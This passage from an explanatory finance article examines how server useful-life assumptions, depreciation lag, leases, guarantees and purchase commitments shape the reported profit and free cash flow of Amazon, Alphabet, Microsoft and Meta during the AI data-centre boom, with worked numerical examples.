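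The usual method, which Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* calls straight-line, charges the same amount every year:

Yearly depreciation = (cost − expected resale value) ÷ useful life

The table below applies this to a company with $200 billion of servers that have no resale value, and operating income of $100 billion a year before depreciation on those servers.

| Useful life | Yearly charge, $ billion | Operating income, each of Years 1 to 3 | Each of Years 4 and 5 | Year 6 | Six years together |
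|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six years | 33.3 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 400 |
| Five years | 40.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 400 |
| Three years | 66.7 | 33.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 400 |

In the first three years, operating income is twice as high with a six-year life as with a three-year life, although the company owns the same servers and has the same customers. Total operating income over six years is the same in all three cases because the useful life affects only when the company records the cost. But if the company assumes six years and the servers become worthless after three, it has to write off the remaining $100 billion at once, which turns a Year 3 profit of $66.7 billion into a loss of $33.3 billion.

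Resale value can narrow the difference. If the company planned to sell the servers for $80 billion after three years, it would record $40 billion of depreciation a year, the same as for a five-year life with no resale value.

### How far costs lag behind spending

Depreciation starts only when equipment is ready for use. At the end of 2025, Meta had $50.5 billion of construction in progress, almost twice as much as a year earlier, according to edgar.tools' *Meta Platforms, Inc. PP&E Disclosure*. This was more than a fifth of what Meta had paid for all its property and equipment, and depreciation on it had not yet begun to reduce profit.

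Growth in spending causes a longer delay. In the next example, a company increases its spending on servers by 50% a year until Year 5 and then holds it steady. Servers bought in one year enter service at the start of the next.

| Year | Spending, $ billion | Charge with a six-year life | With a five-year life | With a three-year life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 72 | 8 | 10 | 16 |
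| 3 | 108 | 20 | 24 | 40 |
| 4 | 162 | 38 | 46 | 76 |
| 5 | 243 | 65 | 78 | 114 |
| 6 | 243 | 106 | 127 | 171 |
| 7 | 243 | 146 | 166 | 216 |
| 8 | 243 | 179 | 200 | 243 |

By the end of Year 5 the company has spent $633 billion and, with a six-year life, charged $131 billion of it against profit. A three-year life would raise that to $246 billion, still well under half of the spending. Most of the lag between spending and depreciation therefore comes from the growth in spending rather than from the choice of useful life. After Year 5 spending stops growing, but the annual charge under a six-year life almost triples in three years.

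Depreciation lags spending because servers bought this year will serve customers for several years, and charging their whole cost immediately would make a growing company look worse than it is. Given this lag, it is a mistake to assume that profit margins during the building phase will continue after it.

The large cloud companies are still early in this process. 李, in *AI支出热潮是否正在埋下“贬值定时炸弹”？*, put the combined yearly depreciation of Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta at about $116 billion, nearly double what it was two years earlier. Their capital expenditure exceeded $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026).

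At AWS, depreciation is already growing much faster than sales. The figures below come from Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes* and include amortization, a related charge, in depreciation.

| Quarter to March | AWS sales, $ billion | Depreciation, $ billion | Depreciation, share of sales | Other costs, share of sales | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
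| 2024 | 25.0 | 2.8 | 11% | 51% | 38% |
| 2025 | 29.3 | 4.4 | 15% | 46% | 39% |
| 2026 | 37.6 | 7.3 | 19% | 43% | 38% |

The operating margin hardly moved because AWS's other costs fell by eight percentage points as a share of sales, about as much as depreciation rose. AWS can keep its margin only if those costs continue to shrink relative to sales, or if sales start growing as fast as depreciation. Sales could do so, since much of the new equipment will bring in revenue, but a steady margin in 2026 doesn't prove that they will.

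### Useful lives at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta

Between 2020 and 2024, the large cloud companies repeatedly raised their estimates of their servers' useful lives. Amazon doubled its estimate from three years to six, which cut annual depreciation on a $12,000 server from $4,000 in 2019 to $2,000 in 2024.

The table draws on the companies' own statements and on filings that Hudson Labs and CapEdge reproduce. The Alphabet figure comes from *Big tech's $680bn buy-now-book-later problem* (Elder, 2026).

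| Company | Start of change | Equipment | Useful life, years | Stated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | January 2020 | Servers | 3 to 4 | Lower depreciation |
| Amazon | January 2022 | Servers | 4 to 5 | With networking, $3.6 billion less depreciation in 2022 |
| Amazon | January 2022 | Networking equipment | 5 to 6 | Included above |
| Amazon | January 2024 | Servers | 5 to 6 | $3.2 billion less depreciation in 2024 |
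| Amazon | January 2025 | Some servers and networking equipment | 6 to 5 | $1.4 billion more depreciation in 2025 |
| Alphabet | 2023 | Data centre equipment | One or two years longer, to 6 | $3 billion more in forecast earnings |
| Microsoft | July 2020 | Servers and network equipment | Raised to 4 | Part of a $17.0 billion rise in operating income |
| Microsoft | July 2022 | Servers and network equipment | 4 to 6 | Lower depreciation |
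| Microsoft | July 2026 | Data centre and office buildings | 15 to 25 | "Minimal benefit" to operating income |
| Meta | January 2025 | Most servers and network assets | Raised to 5.5 | $2.9 billion less depreciation in 2025 |

Changes to the assumed useful life of servers can noticeably affect growth in operating income. In the first quarter of 2024, AWS's operating income was 84% higher than a year earlier. Amazon had lengthened the assumed life of its servers, which reduced depreciation by $897 million that quarter, mostly at AWS. Without that reduction, AWS's operating income would have grown about 66%.

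When a company changes an asset's useful life, it spreads the cost it has not yet charged over the remaining years and leaves the years it has already reported unchanged. A $60,000 server with a four-year life has a yearly charge of $15,000, so $30,000 is left after two years. If the company then extends the life to six years, it spreads that $30,000 over the four remaining years and charges $7,500 a year. Extending the life by half immediately halves the yearly charge, but the company also has to charge $7,500 in each of Years 5 and 6, when it would otherwise have had no charge.

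Microsoft's accounts show this benefit fading. In the second year after its 2022 change, its cloud business's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of supplying customers, fell slightly to 71%, but it would have risen slightly without the change. Hudson Labs' *Microsoft Extended Server Useful Life From 4 to 6 Years* also credits the change with a two-point rise in the whole company's gross margin. This misreads Microsoft's filing, which gave two points as the rise excluding the change.

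On 1 January 2025, Amazon shortened the estimated useful life of some of its servers, while Meta lengthened that of most of its own, even though both companies buy equipment for AI. Amazon cited faster technological development, "particularly in the area of artificial intelligence and machine learning". Some commentators regard the opposite changes as proof that managers choose the figure that suits them.

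Cooper (2026) disagrees in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, because accounting rules define useful life as the time a particular company expects to use an asset, so two companies can own the same server and correctly estimate different lives. The argument is plausible because Meta uses its chips for its own services, while Amazon rents computing to outside customers who may want the newest models. But it doesn't explain why almost all of the companies' earlier changes to their useful-life estimates raised profit.

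Amazon's accounts contain a similar contrast. On the day it shortened the estimated useful life of some servers, it extended that of the heavy equipment supporting its warehouses and data centres from ten years to between ten and thirteen. The change for servers therefore did not reflect greater caution about all its assets.

*Amazon revises server lifespan amid AI shift, impacting 2025 earnings* (Usvyatsky, 2025) reported that Amazon expected its shorter server life to reduce operating income by $0.7 billion in 2025. The extra depreciation for the year was twice that, rising from $217 million in the first quarter to about $500 million in the fourth, probably because the final figure included equipment bought during the year. CapEdge shows a smaller gap for 2022, when Amazon expected a benefit of $3.1 billion and later reported $3.6 billion.

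### Michael Burry's accusation

In November 2025 Michael Burry, the investor known from *The Big Short*, accused the large cloud companies of understating depreciation by extending the useful lives of their equipment while buying chips and servers with a product cycle of two to three years. He called this "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". Fortune (2025) reported his estimate that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, inflating profits by 26.9% at Oracle and 20.8% at Meta.

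If the useful life of AI servers is three years, that estimate now looks low. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft expect capital expenditure of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. Short-lived equipment made up about two-thirds of Microsoft's capital expenditure in the quarter to June (Microsoft, 2026), and servers and network equipment make up about 60% of Alphabet's technical infrastructure (edgar.tools, 2026). At those proportions, the four companies would buy roughly $450 billion of such equipment in 2026. Depreciating it over three years instead of six would raise the annual charge from $75 billion to $150 billion, so the 2026 purchases alone would add $75 billion to depreciation in 2027. The increase due to AI would be smaller because some of the equipment has other uses, but purchases made in 2027 would add to it.

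Burry's argument is weaker where he infers a chip's useful life from the product cycle. An old chip can keep working after a new one is released, just as a haulage company can keep using its lorries after a new model comes out. The charge of fraud needs even more evidence. The companies publish the useful lives they assume for their hardware, their reasons for changing them, and often the effect on profit. Anyone can read and dispute these estimates, and being wrong would not by itself make them fraudulent.

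The chief executives of Nvidia and CoreWeave replied that customers' contracts and the value of older chips contradict the idea that a chip is obsolete after 18 months, according to Briefly's *Was Michael Burry Right About AI Stocks for the Wrong Reason?*. Both companies have a stake in this, since Nvidia sells the chips and CoreWeave rents them out. Evidence that a chip lasts more than 18 months also doesn't show that it lasts six years. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in November 2026 that software can keep old hardware productive for longer.

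Cooper gives a different reason to trust the estimates. A company that assumes too long a life for its equipment must eventually either raise its depreciation or record a loss when it retires the equipment early, and then explain this to investors. This gives managers an incentive to estimate accurately, but it acts slowly, because they get the higher profit now and the correction may come years later, possibly under their successors.

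Cooper thinks the accounting rules are a bigger problem than dishonesty. International rules require a company to depreciate each significant part of an asset separately, but US rules don't. In a $100 million installation, for example, chips worth $60 million might last four years and the remaining equipment ten. Depreciating the parts separately gives a first-year charge of $19 million. Using one average life of 6.4 years, weighted by cost, reduces that charge to $15.6 million. The early charges are lower even if the estimate of each part's life is honest.

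### Retirements, rents and write-downs

The evidence on physical durability favours the cloud companies. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) collects the retirement dates of several Nvidia chips. Google Cloud shut down its last P100s in September 2026, nine years after the chip's launch. Microsoft's Azure retired the V100 after eight years, and both companies retired the K80 after about seven. None of these chips was retired because it had stopped working.

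Breakdowns are also rare. Zeoli cites a US supercomputing centre that replaced 0.36% of its A100 chips and 0.82% of its newer H100s per year. A much higher annual figure of 9% circulates for the H100. It comes from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, which chip and memory faults interrupted 220 times in 54 days. This is a rate of interruptions, not broken chips, and engineers can clear most memory errors with a restart.

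The retirement dates are weaker evidence of a chip's useful life than they seem. Cloud companies keep buying a chip for years after its launch, so counting from launch to retirement overstates how long the later purchases served. A P100 bought three years after launch and retired in 2026 would have served for six years, not nine. These chips also date from before the AI boom, when fleets were much smaller. And a cloud company can keep a chip on its price list even if few customers rent it.

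Rental prices are a more direct test of usefulness. If customers pay well for a four-year-old chip, it hasn't reached the end of its useful life. But Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, warns that the market for used AI chips is thin and that prices swing with shortages and gluts. Microsoft still couldn't meet all its customers' demand in July 2026. During such a shortage, customers who can't get new chips will pay for old ones, so high rents are only weak evidence of what the same chips will earn once supply catches up.

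Better chips also limit what owners can charge for the use of older ones. Microsoft's Maia 200 chip delivers 30% more performance per dollar than the latest generation of other hardware in its data centres. Once such chips are plentiful, a supplier that uses them can charge about 23% less for the same work and still cover its costs. Owners of older chips would have to lower their prices too, even if their chips still worked perfectly.

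There have been few visible write-downs. The clearest case is Amazon, which decided in the fourth quarter of 2024 to retire some servers and networking equipment earlier than it had assumed. It recorded $920 million of accelerated depreciation and related charges that quarter and expected another $0.6 billion in 2025. Amazon also recorded $1.3 billion of asset impairments in 2025, but $610 million of that came in the fourth quarter and was mainly for physical shops, so the total does not show how much value ageing chips lost.

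The scarcity of write-downs doesn't prove that the remaining equipment is worth its book value, which is the part of its cost not yet charged as an expense. Under US rules, a company writes equipment down only if the total cash it expects from using and selling it, not discounted for the time it takes to arrive, is less than the book value. For example, a group of servers might have a book value of $30 billion but a market price of $25 billion. If the company expects $31 billion of cash from them over three years, it records no loss. If it lowers that forecast to $29 billion, it must write the servers down to $25 billion and record a $5 billion loss. The test usually applies to groups of assets, so cash from profitable new chips can also offset poor results from old ones and prevent a write-down.

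### When a server earns most of its money early

Burry and the chipmakers disagree about how long chips last, but operating income can be misleading even if six years is the right lifespan. Zeoli argues that a chip earns most of its money early, while straight-line depreciation spreads its cost evenly. The table below shows a $60,000 server that brings in $24,000 in its first year and 25% less each year than the year before. The rate of decline is invented, and the table ignores electricity and other running costs.

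| Year of service | Revenue, $ thousand | Depreciation | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.0 | 10 | 14.0 |
| 2 | 18.0 | 10 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 13.5 | 10 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 10.1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 10 | −2.4 |
| 6 | 5.7 | 10 | −4.3 |
| Total | 78.9 | 60 | 18.9 |

The owner would keep the server running in Years 5 and 6 because it still brings in cash and the $60,000 is already spent. So the chipmakers can be right that customers keep paying to use old chips, and the accounts can still overstate what new chips earn.

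This matters most during a building boom, when most servers are new. If the company in the earlier spending example owned only servers like this one, its profit in Year 5 would be 47% of revenue. That margin would fall to 24% once steady spending had given it equal numbers of servers of every age, even if nothing had gone wrong and it had made no write-downs.

The size of this effect depends on how quickly revenue falls as a server ages. If an old server earned as much as a new one, its margin would stay the same throughout its life. A shortage of computing capacity slows the decline in revenue, so the accounts may look healthiest just before new supply arrives. Outsiders can't easily measure the decline because the companies publish very little about their depreciation, as Elder notes. Rajgopal tried to reconstruct Meta's fleet of AI chips from public data and had to rely on his own assumptions.

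Even when a company depreciates its AI hardware correctly, its operating income leaves out the cost of capital, because it deducts neither interest nor a return for shareholders. Rajgopal treats whether a company spreads its costs properly as a separate question from whether an investment earns more than its cost of capital. If investors and lenders require 8% a year, $200 billion of new servers must earn $16 billion in the first year on top of depreciation. A data centre that earns less than its required return can still add to operating income, even though it is a poor investment.

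### Share-based pay

Technology companies pay many employees partly in shares. Like depreciation, this is a recurring cost that uses no cash when the company records it. Under US rules, companies deduct it when calculating operating income. Amazon values most of its awards at its share price on the day it grants them and records about half of that value as an expense in the first year.

Some adjusted measures of profit leave out share-based pay, and EBITDA leaves out depreciation. A company with revenue of $100 billion, cash operating costs of $55 billion, depreciation of $20 billion and share-based pay of $10 billion has operating income of $15 billion. Excluding share-based pay raises that to $25 billion, and excluding depreciation as well raises it to $45 billion, three times the operating income.

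Shareholders bear the cost of share-based pay, because either new shares dilute their stakes or the company spends cash buying shares back. Nvidia's adjusted profit became a better measure of what the business earns when the company stopped excluding this pay in 2026. To compare Nvidia with a company that still excludes it, an investor should first subtract the cost from the other company's figure.

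## Free cash flow and the cost of building data centres

Unlike operating income, free cash flow counts the full cost of a server when the company pays for it:

Free cash flow = cash from operations − capital expenditure

Cash from operations is the money a company received from customers minus what it paid suppliers, employees and tax authorities. To calculate it, companies usually start from net income and reverse the entries that involved no cash. Amazon did this for the first quarter of 2026, when it recorded a $16.8 billion gain on Anthropic.

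| First quarter of 2026 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Net income | 30.3 |
| Remove investment gains and other non-operating items | −15.6 |
| Add back depreciation and amortization | +18.9 |
| Add back share-based pay | +4.0 |
| Add back tax recorded but not yet due | +12.8 |
| Changes in inventory, unpaid bills and similar items | −24.4 |
| Cash from operations | 26.0 |
| Capital expenditure, after sale proceeds and incentives | −43.2 |
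| Free cash flow | −17.2 |

The gain on Anthropic raised Amazon's net income, but Amazon subtracts it when calculating operating cash flow. Depreciation lowers net income, and Amazon adds it back. If Amazon had assumed a shorter useful life for its servers, net income would have been lower, but the amount added back would have been correspondingly higher. Tax payments would not have changed, because tax law has its own depreciation schedules, so operating cash flow would have been the same.

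US law lets companies deduct much of the cost of new equipment soon after buying it, so a company that is building quickly can postpone tax, which raises its free cash flow in the meantime. In the year to March 2026 Amazon paid $8.7 billion of income tax, down from $12.7 billion, although its net income rose 38%. Untaxed investment gains explain part of the difference, and early deductions probably explain much of the rest. The benefit from early deductions fades once spending stops growing.

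### Free cash flow at four companies

Amazon reports free cash flow for the latest twelve months, which smooths out the holiday season. It fell from $14.8 billion in the twelve months to September 2025 to about $11.2 billion in December, $1.2 billion in March 2026, minus $7.6 billion in June and minus $42.4 billion in September. Cash from operations kept rising, by $37.6 billion over the year to $168.3 billion, but capital expenditure rose by $94.8 billion, to about $210.7 billion. The last drop looks steeper than it was because the twelve months to June included two Prime Day sales in most large countries, and the twelve months to September included only one.

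Alphabet had its first quarter of negative free cash flow in the spring of 2026. The table combines figures from its filings with figures from Rijo (2026), *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. The symbol ≈ marks amounts calculated from the totals.

| Quarter to | Cash from operations, $ billion | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 48.4 | 24.0 | 24.5 |
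| December 2025 | ≈52.4 | 27.9 | ≈24.5 |
| March 2026 | ≈45.8 | 35.7 | ≈10.1 |
| June 2026 | ≈39.0 | 44.9 | −5.9 |
| September 2026 | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 |

Spending explains most of this decline too, but Alphabet's cash from operations also fell 13% in a year when its operating income rose 30%. Customers owed it more, and its inventory grew from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion in nine months. Alphabet has started selling systems built on its own AI chips, called TPUs, and has to pay for the parts before customers pay for the systems. It will recover this cash if the systems sell.

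Alphabet's free cash flow for the latest twelve months was still positive, at $19.7 billion, but only because that period included the last quarter of 2025. To meet its plan for 2026, Alphabet has to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion by December. If cash from operations matches the year-earlier quarter, free cash flow for 2026 will be about minus $15 billion to minus $25 billion.

Meta's free cash flow fell from $8.55 billion to $784 million in the second quarter, according to Reuters' *Meta Cash Flow Craters As Zuckerberg Doubles Down On AI Spending* (2026), and then to minus $2.1 billion in the third. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*, wrote that Meta's cash on hand had turned negative, but it was free cash flow that had done so, and Meta still had more than $82 billion of cash and securities. Microsoft is the exception among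 the four. In July Amy Hood, its chief financial officer, forecast that free cash flow would stay above zero in the financial year to June 2027.

Legal costs distort both profit and free cash flow, but at different times. Meta deducted about $10 billion from third-quarter operating income for a settlement over teenagers' safety, but it will pay the states over the next decade, according to *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026). Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European fine that it had charged against profit years before, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). It seems to have paid the fine in the third quarter, and without that payment its free cash flow would have been about minus $3.9 billion.

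Capital expenditure in 2026 is forecast to be about $220 billion at Amazon, $195 billion to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $175 billion at Microsoft and $135 billion to $145 billion at Meta. Melissa Otto of S&P Global, whom Gerut quotes, expects total spending on technology infrastructure to rise from $404 billion in 2025 to $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027.

### Why profitable data centres can produce negative free cash flow

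An investment can be profitable even while it uses more cash than it brings in, as a simple model shows. Take the company from the depreciation example, which raises its spending by 50% a year until Year 5 and then holds it steady. Suppose every $100 it spends brings in $30 of cash a year for five years, starting the year after the purchase, and then the equipment is worthless. The company gets back $150 for every $100, a return of about 15% a year. A second company spends the same amounts but receives only $18 a year for every $100, so it loses $10 on each $100 it spends. Neither company has any other business, and the model ignores tax.

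| Year | Spending, $ billion | Cash at $30 per $100 | Free cash flow | Cash at $18 per $100 | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 0 | −48 | 0 | −48 |
| 2 | 72 | 14 | −58 | 9 | −63 |
| 3 | 108 | 36 | −72 | 22 | −86 |
| 4 | 162 | 68 | −94 | 41 | −121 |
| 5 | 243 | 117 | −126 | 70 | −173 |
| 6 | 243 | 190 | −53 | 114 | −129 |
| 7 | 243 | 248 | +5 | 149 | −94 |
| 8 | 243 | 300 | +57 | 180 | −63 |
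| 10 | 243 | 365 | +122 | 219 | −24 |

Both companies have negative free cash flow for the first six years, and it gets worse every year until spending stops growing. In Year 5, an investor looking only at free cash flow would have little reason to prefer one to the other. By Year 10 the first company earns $122 billion a year in cash, while the second is still losing money.

The result doesn't depend on the particular numbers. If spending has grown at a steady rate g for more than five years, and each dollar brings in r a year for five years, then:

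Share of spending covered by cash = r/(1 + g) + r/(1 + g)² + … + r/(1 + g)⁵

With r at 0.30 and g at 50%, the share stays at 52% for as long as the growth continues. The right-hand side is also the formula for the present value of a data centre's future cash, discounted at the rate g. It equals 100% when g equals the data centre's yearly return, which is 15% here. A company of this kind therefore has negative free cash flow whenever its spending grows faster than that return.

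Alphabet's capital expenditure grew 114% in the year to the third quarter, and hardly any investment returns 114% a year. New data centres were therefore bound to use more cash than they brought in, whether or not they turn out to be profitable. Alphabet's total free cash flow stayed positive for so long only because of its advertising business. Even the 52% growth that Otto expects in 2027 is faster than almost any data centre could finance by itself. Negative free cash flow would be better evidence about the quality of the investments if it lasted several years after spending had levelled off.

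A rise in free cash flow can also mislead. If the second company bought nothing in Year 6, its free cash flow would rise from minus $173 billion to plus $114 billion. A sudden improvement at a large cloud company could mean that its data centres had begun to pay off, or that its managers had cut spending because they no longer expected them to.

### Telling good data centres from bad ones

Three other measures distinguish the two companies in Year 5, when both have large negative free cash flow.

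| Year 5 | Company receiving $30 | Company receiving $18 |
|---|---|---|
| Free cash flow, $ billion | −126 | −173 |
| Cash received so far from Year 1 equipment, share of its cost | 120% | 72% |
| Return on invested capital | 12.5% | −2.5% |
| Free cash flow at maintenance spending, $ billion | +39 | −8 |

The cash return on older equipment is the most direct test, because it compares what a group of data centres has earned with what that group cost, and new purchases don't affect it. The large cloud companies don't publish it. As a rough substitute, outsiders can divide the increase in cash from operations by the previous year's capital expenditure. In the model, this gives 30% for the good company and 18% for the bad one during the years of growth. For Amazon in the year to September 2026, it gives 32% ($37.6 billion divided by $115.9 billion). Some of Amazon's extra cash came from shops,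 advertising and postponed tax, so the 32% doesn't show that its data centres earned a good return.

Return on invested capital compares profit with all the money tied up in a business:

Return on invested capital = yearly operating income after tax ÷ capital invested in the business

A simple measure of Alphabet's invested capital adds up property, equipment, leased assets, goodwill and other intangible assets, and excludes stakes in other companies. By Alphabet's figures, this capital rose from $296 billion at the end of 2025 to $406 billion six months later. Quarterly operating income hardly changed, at $39.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $40.6 billion in the third. After tax at 17%, the annualised return on capital held at the start of each quarter fell from about 44% to 33%.

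Both returns are excellent, but readers can't learn much about AI from them, because search advertising earns most of Alphabet's profit and Alphabet does not publish how much capital each business uses. The fall in the return is also a poor guide to how its data centres perform. About 70% of the added capital was either equipment not yet in service, which can't earn anything, or goodwill and other intangible assets, mostly from buying the security company Wiz. It would be worrying if the return kept falling after the new data centres opened.

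The third measure is the cash a company would have left if it bought only enough equipment to replace what wears out. In the model, a fifth of the equipment in service wears out each year, so replacing it costs $78 billion in Year 5. For a real company, analysts often use depreciation to estimate this cost. In the year to March 2026, Amazon's cash from operations was $148.5 billion and its depreciation and amortization was $70.4 billion. By this measure it would have had about $78 billion left, instead of its reported free cash flow of $1.2 billion.

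This shows that Amazon could afford to stop expanding, but it relies on the assumption about useful life that free cash flow avoids. If servers last three years and the accounts assume six, depreciation greatly understates the cost of replacing them. In the model, assuming a six-year life would turn the second company's Year 5 operating loss of $8 billion into a profit of $5 billion and make its return on invested capital positive. Amazon's estimate is also too low because the company had not yet begun depreciating the data centres it was still building.

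### Costs that free cash flow leaves out

Equipment reduces free cash flow only when the company pays for it, which may be months after it arrives. Over the year to March 2026, the value of equipment that Amazon had received but not paid for rose by $17.0 billion. If Amazon had paid those bills promptly, its free cash flow would have been about minus $16 billion and would have turned negative a quarter earlier than it did. Alphabet owed $29.1 billion for property and equipment in June 2026, up from $10.6 billion a year before.

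Leasing delays the cost for much longer. A company that buys a data centre for $10 billion lowers its free cash flow by $10 billion. If it instead rents the same building for $1 billion a year over 15 years, free cash flow falls by only $1 billion in the first year, even though the company has committed to pay $15 billion. Under a finance lease, which resembles buying with a loan, it can be that most of each payment is not subtracted from free cash flow at all, because the accounts treat it as repaying debt. Meta counts these repayments as capital expenditure, as EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026) notes. Amazon and Alphabet don't, so Meta's free cash flow is the stricter measure.

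Amazon took on $26.3 billion of leased assets in the year to March 2026, including property unrelated to AI. By June, Alphabet had signed $85.2 billion of leases that had not yet begun, mostly for data centres. By September the total was $130.5 billion.

A cloud company can also help to build a data centre without buying or renting it. The developer sets up a separate company, which borrows money, builds the data centre and lets it to a tenant, often a young AI company with a weak credit record. Lenders might refuse to rely on such a tenant's rent, so a cloud company such as Alphabet promises to pay if the tenant stops. In return, it may take over the building or sublet it. Alphabet pays nothing unless the tenant defaults, and it leaves the developer's debt out of its own accounts because it does not control the developer.

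*Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B* (Sean, 2026) reports that Alphabet's guarantees of other companies' data centre rent rose from $16.9 billion at the end of 2025 to $48.0 billion in September 2026. Alphabet had agreed to guarantee another $27.7 billion, including $10.0 billion for Crux AI, its minority-owned venture with the investment firm Blackstone. A further $22.8 billion of guarantees, mainly for power equipment, brought the total to $98.5 billion.

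That total is the most Alphabet could have to pay, and the likely cost is far lower. The buildings have value, and while computing is scarce Alphabet could probably use them itself. But the tenants are most likely to default together if demand for AI falls, and Alphabet would then receive many data centres when it had least use for them.

Free cash flow is also calculated before deducting the cash that companies pay for stakes in their customers and some of what they spend on employees' share awards. In the first half of 2026 Alphabet spent a net $12.1 billion on these awards, mostly to pay employees' taxes on them. Its free cash flow in the same period was $4.3 billion.

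### What Alphabet's trillion dollars of commitments cover

A purchase commitment is a signed contract to buy something the supplier has not yet delivered. It doesn't appear on the balance sheet or in free cash flow until delivery or payment. Rijo's headline total for Alphabet at the end of September 2026 is $1.08 trillion, nearly all of it purchase commitments ($924.4 billion) and leases that had not begun ($130.5 billion). The total evidently leaves out most of the guarantees, since including them all would bring it to $1.15 trillion.

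Alphabet's June filing gives the fullest account of what the purchase commitments are for. They stood at $811.0 billion then, having risen by almost $500 billion in three months, according to 金融界's *Alphabet(GOOGL.US)AI军备竞赛“押注”加速* (2026). About $200.7 billion was due within a year. Contracts with more than a year left to run accounted for $707.0 billion, and fell into three groups:

- Long-term supply agreements make up the great majority. They reserve suppliers' future production of data centre equipment and of parts for products Alphabet sells, and mostly run until 2030.
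- Energy contracts for data centres last up to 26 years. Alphabet generally has to pay for a minimum amount of energy even if it doesn't use it.
- Content licences, a category that in Alphabet's accounts mainly concerns YouTube.

The remaining $104 billion presumably consists mostly of ordinary purchase orders due within a year.

The trillion dollars of commitments therefore partly overlaps with Alphabet's capital expenditure. When Alphabet pays for servers under a supply agreement, the payment is capital expenditure, although 金融界 describes the commitments as separate from the capital expenditure budget. Adding the commitments to forecasts of capital expenditure would count those servers twice. Parts for the TPU systems that Alphabet sells will instead become inventory, and energy will become an operating cost.

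Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. *Hyperscalers commit nearly $2 trillion to secure AI hardware and memory* (Shilov, 2026) ranked Alphabet first by a wide margin, but the large buyers count their commitments differently (Sean, 2026, *Purchase Commitments, Explained*).

Commitments are good evidence that managers expect demand, because they are expensive to escape, but they are not evidence that customers will pay enough. They also make free cash flow at a maintenance level of spending more hypothetical, since a company that has promised to buy equipment until 2030 can't simply stop when demand weakens.

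### How much of the spending debt now funds

Alphabet issues its bonds for "general corporate purposes", so nobody can trace a particular bond to a data centre. But if a company's capital expenditure exceeds its cash from operations, it must have taken at least the difference from lenders, shareholders or its savings.

| Company and period | Cash from operations, $ billion | Capital expenditure | Share covered by cash from operations |
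|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, year to September 2026 | 168.3 | 210.7 | 80% |
| Alphabet, nine months to September 2026 | 127.1 | 132.0 | 96% |
| Alphabet, third quarter of 2026 | 42.3 | 51.4 | 82% |
| Meta, third quarter of 2026 | 32.8 | 34.9 | 94% |

By this measure, the companies still paid for at least four-fifths of their building out of their own businesses. But they borrowed much more than the shortfall. Amazon raised $53.4 billion of long-term debt in the first quarter of 2026, more than its shortfall for the year to September. Alphabet borrowed about $85 billion in the first nine months of 2026, equal to 64% of its capital expenditure, and raised another $62 billion by selling shares.

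Alphabet strictly needed little of its new money for data centres. In the first half of the year it raised $106 billion from lenders and shareholders, even though its free cash flow was still slightly positive. It spent $34 billion on acquisitions and $22 billion on stakes in private companies, and added to its reserves. But one could equally say that its own cash paid for the acquisitions and debt paid for the data centres. A fair summary is that debt was directly funding up to a fifth of data-centre construction and allowing the companies to do everything else at the same time.

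The cost of this borrowing is still small but growing quickly. Alphabet's interest for the second quarter was $1.6 billion, up from $0.35 billion a year earlier. Its income statement showed only $1.3 billion, because accounting rules treat interest on unfinished construction as part of the cost of the building. The debt will also outlast the equipment. The dollar bonds that Alphabet sold in early 2026 have an average life of 15 years. Over that time, it will have to replace servers with a six-year life twice.

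Alphabet can easily carry that debt as long as people keep clicking on its advertisements. In June it had $242.5 billion of cash and securities. That total included listed shares, probably including much of its stake in SpaceX, whose share price fell in the following quarter.

Meta may come to depend more on investors. It has proposed a new class of shares that would let it raise money without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control, and said in its filing on the proposal that it may need hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Negative $2.12 Billion Free Cash Flow as AI Spending Rises* (2026). *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) argues that the health of the boom depends on whether capital markets keep funding it. That funding could matter even if AI is profitable. By the end of Year 6, the model company has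 used $450 billion more than it has earned, and if investors stopped funding it then, it would have to cut back on data centres that return 15% a year.

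## Recurring revenue, run rates and backlog

Cloud companies can recover the cost of their data centres only if customers keep buying computing and AI models for years. Companies describe these purchases with several measures that sound alike but can give very different amounts for the same customer.

Suppose a bank signs a three-year contract with an AI developer on 1 January. It pays $1 million a month for a subscription that it can't cancel. It also pays for extra use, which comes to $0.5 million in January. At the end of the month, the developer could report any of these figures:

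| Measure | Calculation | $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription revenue | One month's fee | 1.0 |
| Usage-based revenue | Extra use in January | 0.5 |
| Annual recurring revenue | Monthly subscription × 12 | 12 |
| Run rate | All January revenue × 12 | 18 |
| Bookings | Full value of contracts signed in January | 36 |
| Backlog | Contract value not yet earned | 35 |

Accounting rules define revenue and backlog, which appears in the notes to the accounts as remaining performance obligations. Each company chooses its own definitions of recurring revenue and run rate. Some include usage fees in annual recurring revenue, which makes it the same as a run rate.

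The bank owes the subscription fee even if its staff never use the model, whereas usage-based revenue stops when they stop using it. Most of Anthropic's revenue is usage-based, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Customers pay for tokens, the small units of data that a model processes. A programmer who uses Claude every day will probably pay again next month, so the revenue may well recur even though the programmer hasn't committed to paying it.

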